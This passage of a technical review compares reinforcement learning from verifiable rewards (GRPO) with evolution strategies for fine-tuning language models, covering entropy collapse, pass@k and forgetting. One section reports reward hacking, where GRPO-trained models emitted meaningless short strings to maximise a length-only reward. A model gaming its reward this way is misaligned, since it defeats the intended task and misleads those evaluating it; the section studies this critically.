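H is the maximum answer length in tokens and |D| is the number of prompts. In the two-answer example, the bound allows a gap of 0.71, and the true gap is 0.50. If a best answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A tiny gradient then guarantees almost nothing about how good the policy is. Shen also proved that the size of the gradient is at most twice the entropy, so a policy with almost no randomness barely changes, whether its answers are good or bad.

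The assumption of separate logits also matters. Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and gives three answers with probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), 10 and e^θ, and rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1. The expected reward is lowest, at about 0.12, near θ = −0.42. Starting from any smaller θ, exact gradient ascent makes the best answer less likely and approaches a reward of 0.5. A language model's answers all depend on shared weights, so the theorems do not rule out this kind of failure.

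In a very simple experiment, small models did not get trapped. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single maths problem, sampling one answer per round and using the raw reward of 0 or 1. All three learned to solve the problem every time. A Llama model went from a success rate of about 0.1 to 1 in around 200 rounds, in each of five runs. Wrong answers earned 0, so they gave no reward signal and could not make the right answer less likely. However, when the initial success rate was below 0.05, accuracy on other problems dropped drastically. Learning a single problem from a success rate of 0.1 is also much easier than starting from 0.001.

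### How entropy collapses

Researchers usually track exploration by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Cui and colleagues measured this entropy in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters as they trained them on maths and coding, without trying to preserve it. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. By step 800, both figures were above 93%. *ReflectRL* (2026) reports a similar fall in entropy under GRPO, from 0.97 to below 0.03 by step 250.

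Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between test performance R and entropy 𝓗 with the curve

R = −a·exp(𝓗) + b

which puts the ceiling at b − a, where the entropy has run out. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models predicted performance over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. They concluded that the model trades entropy for reward.

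This fit is weaker evidence than it looks that models trade entropy for performance. Entropy and performance both change quickly and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither caused the other. A model that always gives the same correct answer has zero entropy and a perfect score. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, kept the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting level throughout training, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems still rose. Cui and colleagues note that other training setups show different patterns.

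The cause of the fall is clearer. For a softmax policy with separate logits, Cui and colleagues show that one step of size η changes the entropy by approximately

−η × Cov(log π, π × A)

where π is the probability of a token and A its advantage. Making an already probable token more probable lowers the entropy, while reinforcing a rare token raises it. In their GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B the covariance stayed positive throughout, and it was higher for easy prompts.

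Jin and colleagues tested how the sign of the advantage affects entropy. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages left an entropy of 0.015, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left 0.884. Reinforcing successes therefore causes most of the entropy collapse. However, both restricted versions scored more than two points below GRPO on maths.

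The lost variety may be useful. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that direct the reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however", and that self-correction tends to appear when entropy is high. These correlations don't show that raising entropy would improve reasoning.

### Whether restoring entropy raises scores

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds λ times the entropy to the objective. Shen argues that it works poorly for language models because it pulls the policy towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, when almost every token is wrong at any given position. With λ = 0.002, an answer length of 200 tokens, a vocabulary of 150,000 and a single best answer, the bonus adds about 4.8 to Shen's bound on the gap, while the reward for a correct answer may be only 1. In a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus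 helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when only one was.

Shen's alternative, the clamped bonus, leaves out the least probable quarter or third of tokens when computing the entropy, and adjusts λ during training. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.0% over six maths benchmarks with GRPO, 45.2% with the ordinary bonus and 46.8% with the clamped one. A distilled reasoning model of the same size averaged 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Shen reports the checkpoint with the highest average test score for each method.

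Other remedies act on particular tokens. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit, so that rare tokens can gain more probability per batch. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrict the updates on tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Jin and colleagues change the weight of tokens with positive advantages to keep the entropy near a target. They compared these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging over five maths benchmarks:

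| Method | Entropy | Average accuracy | Problems solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Reweighting positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

All the remedies restored entropy, but the best of them raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points. A method that adds an entropy term to the advantage raised it by 0.6 points, even though its entropy ended slightly lower than GRPO's. On coding and instruction-following tests, ordinary GRPO had the highest average accuracy. The remedies had a larger effect on the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, which Clip-Cov raised by 4.6 points.

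The gains seem to depend on the model. In verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page of the training library that Cui and colleagues used, their method beats GRPO by an average of 2.0 points for a 7B model and 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B. KL-Cov raised the 32B model's average from 45.8% to 52.2%, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 21.8% to 36.8%. A larger model may be able to find more good answers by sampling, but Jin and colleagues tested KL-Cov on a different 7B model and training set, so model size is not the only possible explanation.

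*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) uses rejection sampling to make the entropy follow a chosen curve, and reports better results than earlier methods that preserve entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) balances the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it, and reports the best results on six maths benchmarks with two base models.

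### How far these studies demonstrate local optima

Jin and colleagues write that entropy collapse leads to "premature convergence to suboptimal local minima". Their experiments do not test this claim, because they measure entropy and scores, which can be the same for a run on a plateau as for one at a local optimum. Shen also describes policies that get stuck at suboptimal points, but the paper's theorem shows only that low entropy makes the gradient small.

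Some evidence suggests that these runs had not converged, and that further training improved the training objective with little benefit on new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH dataset. Accuracy on held-out problems levelled off at around 72% after the fifth pass, but success on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%. Jin and colleagues similarly found that more updates per batch raised the training reward but improved average maths accuracy by less than one point.

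The 32B result is the best evidence here that ordinary GRPO can stop short of what a model could achieve. But it is only a difference in test scores, which cannot establish that the training reward has a spurious optimum. A first check would be to estimate the gradient at the stalled weights from a very large number of samples and take small steps along it. Steady gains would indicate a plateau or noisy gradient estimates rather than a spurious optimum.

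### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A related dispute is about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Average accuracy (pass@1) can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose training raises the probability that a sampled answer is correct from 0.3 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.01 to 0.0001 on another. Average pass@1 rises from 0.155 to 0.45, but average pass@256 falls from 0.96 to 0.51.

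*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32B base model was ahead by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check used only two problems.

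Lucky guesses explain little of the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. Low entropy does not fully explain the result either. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems at large k. Raising the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32 during training helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k they plotted, which fits the idea that demonstrations can supply answers the model would rarely sample.

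Chen and colleagues reply that falling pass@256 does not mean the model has learned nothing new. In their run, average pass@256 on two hard benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. They blame continued training on problems the model can already solve. For a problem with an estimated success rate of 1/8, pass@256 is already practically 1, so further training cannot raise pass@256 but can still reduce the variety of the model's answers.

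This estimate is too optimistic for hard problems. A problem with a true success rate of 0.001 sometimes yields one correct answer in eight samples by luck, although its pass@256 is 23%. Reinforcing that success could raise pass@256 substantially.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight answers had failed. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Under GRPO, a group of eight failures would give no signal, but Chen and colleagues used rewards of +1 and −1, so each failure lowers the probability of the sampled wrong answer and raises the total probability of the others. They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number became unsolvable. Chance could account for some of these changes in both directions. With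 a success rate of 0.001, 256 attempts all fail 77% of the time, and a second set of 256 could include a success without any training.

Larger changes are harder to attribute to chance. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained an image-input model to find paths through mazes. The base model solved none of the mazes that needed at least five steps and two turns, even with 512 samples. After training, the model solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current training mostly preserves the set of problems the base model can solve, but notes the argument that results may differ in areas where the base model had less training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that this set can shrink in one stage of training and expand in another.

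Jin and colleagues' results are mixed even within mathematics. After GRPO, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 33% to 57%, a gain of seven problems. The same measure fell from 95.6% to 90.8% on MATH500 and from 60.3% to 55.5% on Minerva. The base model might still catch up on AIME with more attempts.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A softmax gives every possible answer some probability, so even an untrained model would eventually produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If an ability is new only when the base model gave the answer zero probability, then raising a success rate from one in a billion to one in two counts as sharpening, even though no one could have sampled the base model often enough to find the answer.

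## Evolution strategies compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning holds the weights fixed while it samples different answers. Evolution strategies (ES) vary the weights and score each changed model on its most probable answers. A good answer that the current model would almost never sample may be the most probable answer of a slightly different model, so ES could make progress where reinforcement learning samples no good answers to reinforce. Its random changes to the weights might also move a model past a spurious minimum. Several groups have compared the two methods directly, and their results conflict.

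### The ES update

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported the first use of ES on all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, each with one standard normal number per weight.
2. Make N copies of the model with weights θ + σεᵢ, where σ is the size of the noise, and score each copy on a set of problems.
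3. Subtract the mean score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation to get zᵢ.
4. Move the weights by the average of the noise lists, weighted by zᵢ and scaled by a learning rate α:

θ(new) = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ zᵢεᵢ

Suppose four copies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the values of z are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update is 0.354α(ε₄ − ε₁), which moves the weights towards the best copy and away from the worst. The two average copies have no effect. If a weight had noise of −0.5 in the worst copy and 1.2 in the best, it rises by 0.60α, or 0.0003 when α is 0.0005.

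The update depends only on the copies' relative scores. It would be the same if the unperturbed model had scored 0.7, higher than all four copies, or if the copies had scored 0.398, 0.400, 0.400 and 0.402.

Apart from the division by the standard deviation, the expected update follows the gradient of a smoothed reward, the average reward over all the models the noise could produce. Smoothing can remove a spurious minimum if the noise is wide enough. In the one-variable loss from the start of this report, x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.1x, averaging over noise of size σ adds 1.5σ²x² and a constant. Both minima remain at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 0.45 the worse one, near x = 0.95, has disappeared and every downhill path leads to the better one. In this example, σ has to be about half the distance from the worse minimum to the top of the hump to remove that minimum.

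ES never computes a gradient, so it needs little more memory than running the model. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seed for each noise list and regenerate the list when they need it. Their copies of the model always output the most probable token, so differences in score come from the weights, not from random sampling.

### Scores on Countdown

The main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 17 from 49, 41 and 73 with 49 − (73 − 41). Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for every model, whereas earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. They trained on 200 problems for 500 iterations, tested on 2,000 others, and gave reinforcement learning the same number of scored answers.

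The paper's original baselines were GRPO and PPO, run in two small open-source implementations. PPO is an older method that uses a second model to estimate how good an answer will be. The February 2026 version adds GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO, both run in the training library verl. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the best result from each group of baselines.

| Model | Untrained | Original baselines | verl baselines | ES |
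|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

The gap was most striking on the smallest model, where ES scored 14.4% and reinforcement learning scored 0.3% to 0.5%, but it almost disappears with verl. ES still leads on all seven models, though its average lead over the best baseline falls from 14.4 points to 7.0. The verl baselines may still be too weak, because the appendix lists one default configuration for them, even though the main text describes a separate search for each reinforcement learning experiment.

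Qiu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES on the MATH dataset and found it competitive with three published models trained by reinforcement learning. They chose the ES checkpoints partly by their scores on the test benchmarks, which favours ES. ES also raised scores from 2.5% to 69.5% on small Sudoku grids and from 0.2% to 29.5% on the abstract pattern puzzles of ARC-AGI, but Qiu and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on these puzzles.

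### Reward hacking in the conciseness task

In the experiment most relevant to alignment, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The only two training prompts were "3+5", with the answer "8", and a question about whether penguins can fly if all birds can, with the answer "No". The reward was the negative of the difference in character count between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. It did not depend on whether the answer was correct, so any single character earned the maximum reward on the first prompt.

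Some GRPO runs exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. This happened when the KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the original model, was absent or weak (0.01). A stronger penalty prevented it. ES produced no such answers, even without a penalty.

The table shows averages and standard deviations over four runs on eight new prompts. The reward is rescaled so that 1 means a perfect length and 0 means a length that is off by 2,000 characters. Qiu and colleagues left out the runs that hacked the reward, so the first two rows overstate GRPO's performance.

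| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

ES was more consistent than GRPO. The paper claims that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times as high, but that figure compares the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable ES setting. The ratio is about 5 between the best-scoring settings of each method, and four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

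Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons why ES did not hack the reward. The first is that ES optimises the average reward over many perturbed copies of the model, so a trick that works only at very precise weights scores badly. This would not protect against a trick that works across a wide region of weights. The second is that sampling token by token gives reinforcement learning many chances to sample a bad answer. Over 1,000 iterations with 30 answers to each of two prompts, GRPO samples 60,000 answers, so a meaningless string with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about six times and receive a high reward each time. Under ES, the string receives no reward until it becomes the most probable output of some perturbed copy.

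If the second reason is right, ES avoided the hack because it explored fewer answers, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a wider search. It would then also miss rare good answers. A GRPO run with less random sampling could test this, but the paper doesn't include one. Qiu and colleagues also propose, without testing it, that ES is less likely to erode a model's ethical guardrails. Two training prompts and a reward that ignores correctness are a narrow basis for a general claim about reward hacking.

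### How far ES moves the weights

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared the weights that ES and GRPO reach. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, maths, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading comprehension (BoolQ), with 200 training problems for each task. GRPO had no KL penalty, and ES used a population of 30, σ = 0.0015 and α = 0.00075.

| | Untrained | GRPO | ES, 100 iterations | ES, 300 iterations |
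|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Maths | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| Computation, relative to GRPO | – | 1 | 3.7 | 11.2 |

ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy. ES with 300 iterations was the most accurate on every task, but it used an estimated 11 times as much computation as GRPO. Even the shorter ES runs generated about 600,000 answers per task, compared with about 40,000 for GRPO. The extra work need not take proportionally longer, because ES is easy to run on many processors, which only need to exchange seeds and scores.

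ES moved the weights much farther from their pretrained values than GRPO did. After training on Countdown, the distance was 87.28 for ES and 1.00 for GRPO. After training on all four tasks in sequence, it was 173.00 for ES and 1.84 for GRPO. GRPO left 88% of the weights within 0.00001 of their starting values after Countdown, while ES left 3.8%.

Almost all of the ES distance is random drift. Suppose a weight has no effect on the reward. Its noise is then unrelated to the scores, and because the squares of the z values always add up to N, its change in one step has variance (α/N)² × N = α²/N. Independent changes add up over d weights and T steps, so the expected squared distance is

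α²dT/N

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the predicted squared distance is 7,500, which gives a distance of about 87. The formula has no fitted constants. In longer, 500-step runs, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted in the Qwen model and 2.4% faster in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

In Hoy and colleagues' model of ES, the expected useful movement, along the gradient, is at most α per step, or 0.075 over 100 steps. The square of that distance is less than a millionth of the total squared distance, so nearly all the movement is random drift. Random drift in 4 billion dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any fixed direction, which explains why the ES and GRPO changes had a cosine similarity of only around 0.0001. This near-orthogonality is therefore not evidence that ES learned the task in a different way.

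Hoy and colleagues then measured accuracy at three evenly spaced points on the straight line between the ES and GRPO weights and found no barrier. The interpolated models scored about as well as the ES and GRPO models, and sometimes better. The random-walk account predicts this, because most of the difference between the two sets of weights lies in directions that hardly affect the reward.

ES also gave more consistent results across three training seeds. The standard deviation of Countdown accuracy was 0.7 points for ES and 4.9 for GRPO. But part of that difference must come from the testing, because even before training, the same model's maths score had a standard deviation of 0.35 points in the ES runs and 4.0 in the GRPO runs.

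### Forgetting

Drift that does not affect the reward can still damage other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

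The random-walk formula may explain why longer training did harm with no benefit. The drift continues at the same rate after the reward has stopped improving, so the weights are about 1.6 times as far from the start after 500 iterations as after 200. Stopping early limits the distance. A larger population also reduces it, but halving the distance takes four times as many copies and four times the computation.

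These results seem to contradict the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues measured. Measurements by Hoy and colleagues may reconcile the two, because they also cover tasks other than the one in training. After training on Countdown, the median KL divergence on Countdown answers was 0.20 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. However, training on maths next changed the model's chemistry answers by a median of 0.31 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. Qiu and colleagues measured KL divergence only on short questions like those they had trained on, which would not reveal drift on other tasks.

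General knowledge showed the same pattern when Hoy and colleagues trained on the tasks in sequence. After Countdown alone, the score on the MMLU test fell from 77.5% to 77.0% under both methods. After all four tasks, it was 73.8% for ES and 78.3% for GRPO. Instruction-following showed the opposite pattern, rising by 2.2 points under ES and falling by 1.3 under GRPO.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that large weight movement causes forgetting. In their runs, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet performance on tasks outside the training set mostly held up. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on 200 problems, whereas they used the much larger GSM8K dataset. Overfitting may have contributed, but ES also learned less in their experiments, which would reduce forgetting too.

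They also set every change smaller than 0.0015 to zero, which removed between 78% and 93% of the changes, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. They conclude from this that a small subset of weights produces the gains. But keeping only the largest changes would preserve much of the benefit even if every weight contributed equally. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 7.5% of changes that remained made up 41% of the squared distance. If the changes were random drift plus a faint signal spread evenly over all the weights, that 7.5% would also contain roughly 41% of the signal.

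### Variety of correct answers

Ba and colleagues mainly claim that ES preserves a wider range of correct solutions. They gave ES and GRPO the same amount of computation and made two passes over GSM8K. The table's middle column gives accuracy on GSM8K with one attempt. The last column gives the share of problems solved within 32 attempts, averaged over GSM8K and five other benchmarks. Each cell lists results for the untrained model, GRPO and ES, in that order.

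| Model | GSM8K, one attempt (%) | Six benchmarks, 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3 / 78.1 / 73.2 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7 / 84.7 / 81.6 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 / 92.3 / 91.0 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |

With 32 attempts, ES did better than GRPO in all three models. In 15 of 18 comparisons, GRPO did worse than the untrained model with both 16 and 32 attempts, the pattern Yue and colleagues had found. In the 1.5B model, entropy dropped substantially under GRPO and stayed nearly level under ES.

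Much of this could be because ES learned less. On GSM8K, the training task, GRPO gained 7.8 and 7.0 points on the two smaller models, while ES gained 2.9 and 3.9. ES lost 0.8 points on the 7B model. A model that has not been fine-tuned keeps all its variety, so a fair test would stop GRPO early, at the accuracy ES reached, and compare the two with 32 attempts. Ba and colleagues do not report this comparison.

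Part of this objection does not apply to a harder test, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained for one pass over a set of difficult maths problems. Before training, the model solved an average of 77.4% of problems across four competition-style benchmarks within 32 attempts. This rose to 78.9% with ES and 78.0% with GRPO. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, and on each of those the two methods differed by a single problem.

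Ba and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect variety. Suppose one perturbed copy solves a problem 80% of the time and another never does. If each makes one attempt, at least one succeeds 80% of the time. A single model with the same average success rate, 40%, succeeds at least once in two attempts only 64% of the time. This advantage applies to the population of copies, but developers deploy one model. Ba and colleagues prove that an update improves the model's success over repeated attempts if a reward-weighted mixture of the copies beats the current model by a large enough margin and the updated model's success rates stay close enough to the mixture's. The GSM8K and competition results do not show whether these conditions hold.

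### When every perturbed copy is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) show in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that ES can improve a model even when none of the copies is better than the current model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sudoku and on Countdown, using all 800 problems in every iteration. At first, a substantial share of the copies beat the current model. This share fell to zero partway through training, but the model kept improving.

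Their explanation combines slope and curvature. Let g be the gradient of the reward, and let Q be the matrix of its downward curvatures. The trace tr(Q) is the sum of those curvatures and tr(Q²) the sum of their squares. The reward also fluctuates irregularly over very small changes in the weights, and s is the size of those fluctuations. The expected improvement from one update is then approximately

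α‖g‖² / √(‖g‖² + σ²tr(Q²)/2 + s²/σ²) − α²tr(Q)/(2N)

The first term is progress up the slope, and the second is the damage from the random part of the update.

Suppose the current model scores 0.7, the slope is 0.1, and the reward curves downward with curvature 0.1 in each of 10,000 directions. With σ = 0.02 and no small-scale fluctuations, the copies score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.0035, so none comes close to 0.7. The curvature lowers every copy's score by nearly the same amount, because noise lists in so many dimensions have nearly the same length. The small differences between copies still depend partly on the slope, so with α = 0.001 and 30 copies, each update raises the reward by about 0.00004.

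This example also shows why a population of 30 can be enough. The average update lowers the reward with 5 copies, because the second term outweighs the first, but raises it with 30. An unlimited population would increase the gain only to 0.00006. Dailey and colleagues found that the gain levelled off in the same way when they measured single updates from saved Sudoku models. Their explanation complements Liang and colleagues' proposal that a few steep directions determine most of the improvement.

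The choice of noise size σ is a trade-off, because irregular fluctuations obscure the differences between good and bad directions when σ is too small, and curvature obscures them when it is too large. On Sudoku, σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.00025 produced more copies that beat the current model than σ = 0.001 did, but training progressed much less. Ba and colleagues suggested that small noise traps the search near a local optimum, but they did not test for a trap, and the trade-off explains the slow progress without one.

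Averaging over the population also helps. When Dailey and colleagues moved the model only towards the best of the 30 copies, by the length of a normal update, it improved, but less than with the full weighted average.

### Small populations and instability

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the steps at full length even when the scores carry almost no information. In the four-copy example, scores between 0.398 and 0.402 move the weights as far as scores between 0.2 and 0.6. Cho and Han (2026) argue in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that this explains why very small populations fail.

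They perturb the weights in opposite pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε, and use the difference between the two scores. With right-or-wrong scoring on a small batch, the scores often tie, and the pair then gives no information. For a batch of B problems, they estimate the chance of a tie as

1 / √(4πB × p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

where p is the model's accuracy and ρ measures how often the two copies get the same problems right. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on 16 GSM8K problems, p is 0.466 and ρ is 0.424, which gives 0.19, as they also found in practice. Two pairs therefore both tie less than 4% of the time, so ties alone cannot explain why training with two pairs collapsed.

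When Cho and Han normalised the score differences, accuracy fell towards zero for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on both GSM8K and a question-classification task. With the raw differences, no run collapsed, and every run improved except the 0.5B model on GSM8K. But they used the same learning rate in both conditions. In the 1.5B example, a typical raw difference is about 0.13, so removing the normalisation also made the steps about one-seventh as long. A normalised run with a lower learning rate might have been stable too.

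Normalisation seems to help with larger populations, where Ba and colleagues got higher training rewards with it than without. They also found that larger models tolerate smaller populations. The training reward of Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 0.478 to 0.442 between steps 100 and 300 with 8 perturbations per step, but rose from 0.509 to 0.529 with 64. In the 3B model, 16 perturbations did almost as well as 64, but that model was already scoring around 0.9, which left less room for population size to make a difference.

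### Why ES sometimes scores higher

Weak baselines probably explain a good part of ES's lead on Countdown. Abdi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the ES code of Qiu and colleagues and GRPO from verl. Llama-3.2-1B reached 15.2% with ES, close to the original 16.8%, but 37.6% with GRPO, far above the 14.9% of the best original or verl baseline. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. GRPO also scored higher in five of the six comparisons on other maths datasets. Abdi and colleagues report the highest accuracy on validation data, which inflates the scores of both methods. Their ES score for Qwen is also well above the original 37.3%, so the two set-ups differ in more than the GRPO code.

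Learning the answer format could account for some of the gain over the untrained models. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a correct Countdown answer earns a reward of 1.1, apparently 1 for the answer and 0.1 for the format. Their untrained Sudoku model answered one puzzle by copying the example grid from the prompt, which was not a valid solution. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.7% of Countdown problems when Qiu and colleagues tested it and 7.5% when Ba and colleagues did, so the measured starting point depends heavily on the prompt and the scoring. Ba and colleagues also found that the untrained model solved 57% of problems when allowed 32 attempts at each. ES may therefore have made existing abilities more reliable, as reinforcement learning often does, though the two groups used different test problems.

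Format could explain why ES beat reinforcement learning only if reinforcement learning failed to learn the format. That may have happened with the original baselines on the smallest Qwen model, where their scores stayed at 0.5% or less. It is unlikely for the 7B model, where every method scored above 50%.

Qiu and colleagues prefer the explanation that ES smooths a jagged reward, though they acknowledge having no direct evidence for it. Dailey and colleagues found a jagged reward when they moved a 7B model's weights along a random line. But both groups scored only the most probable answer, and a tiny change in the weights can switch which token is most probable. GRPO optimises the average reward over sampled answers, which changes smoothly with the weights, but it estimates this average from few samples, so the estimates are noisy. Giving GRPO many more samples per problem would show whether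 this noise holds it back.

Little evidence suggests that ES escapes poor optima. Late in the runs of Dailey and colleagues, none of the perturbed copies was better than the current model, so ES was climbing a local slope, as gradient methods do, rather than jumping to better regions. Smoothing could still have removed small dips in the reward, but noise that makes nearly all copies worse does not reach a better basin.

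The lack of a barrier between the ES and GRPO solutions is also evidence against the idea that ES escaped a local optimum where GRPO was stuck. If it had, performance should drop somewhere on the line between the two solutions. If performance instead improved all the way from the GRPO weights to the ES weights, GRPO would not have been at a local optimum, because small steps towards the ES weights would have raised its reward. GRPO's lower performance would then more likely be due to slow progress, noisy gradients or stopping too soon.

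The test by Hoy and colleagues is too coarse to settle this. They measured accuracy instead of training loss, and after training on Countdown, their test points were about 22 apart in weight space, while GRPO had moved only 1 from the pretrained weights. They could therefore have missed a narrow barrier close to the GRPO solution. ES and GRPO also reached similar accuracy, so there was hardly a poor optimum to escape from. A more informative test would use a model on which ES clearly outperforms GRPO, such as Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, and measure the training reward at closely spaced points starting from the GRPO weights.

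Another way to look for a better basin is to start GRPO from weights trained with ES. Ba and colleagues did this in four models, splitting the total number of updates equally between the two methods. If ES had reached a region with better solutions, GRPO should have finished with higher accuracy from there than from the pretrained weights. Its average accuracy with one attempt was 0.2 to 0.6 points lower in all four models, although it had only half as many GRPO updates as the runs from pretrained weights.

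## Random sampling near the pretrained weights

Evolution strategies improve a model over hundreds of updates. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) instead made thousands of random changes to the pretrained weights in a single round and kept the ones that scored best. This can work only if good solutions are common near the pretrained weights, in which case fine-tuning would be unlikely to get stuck.

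### How common better models are

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random change to the weights raises a model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001, drawn separately for each weight. If 30 of 500 perturbed models beat the original by 5 points or more, the density at that margin is about 0.06.

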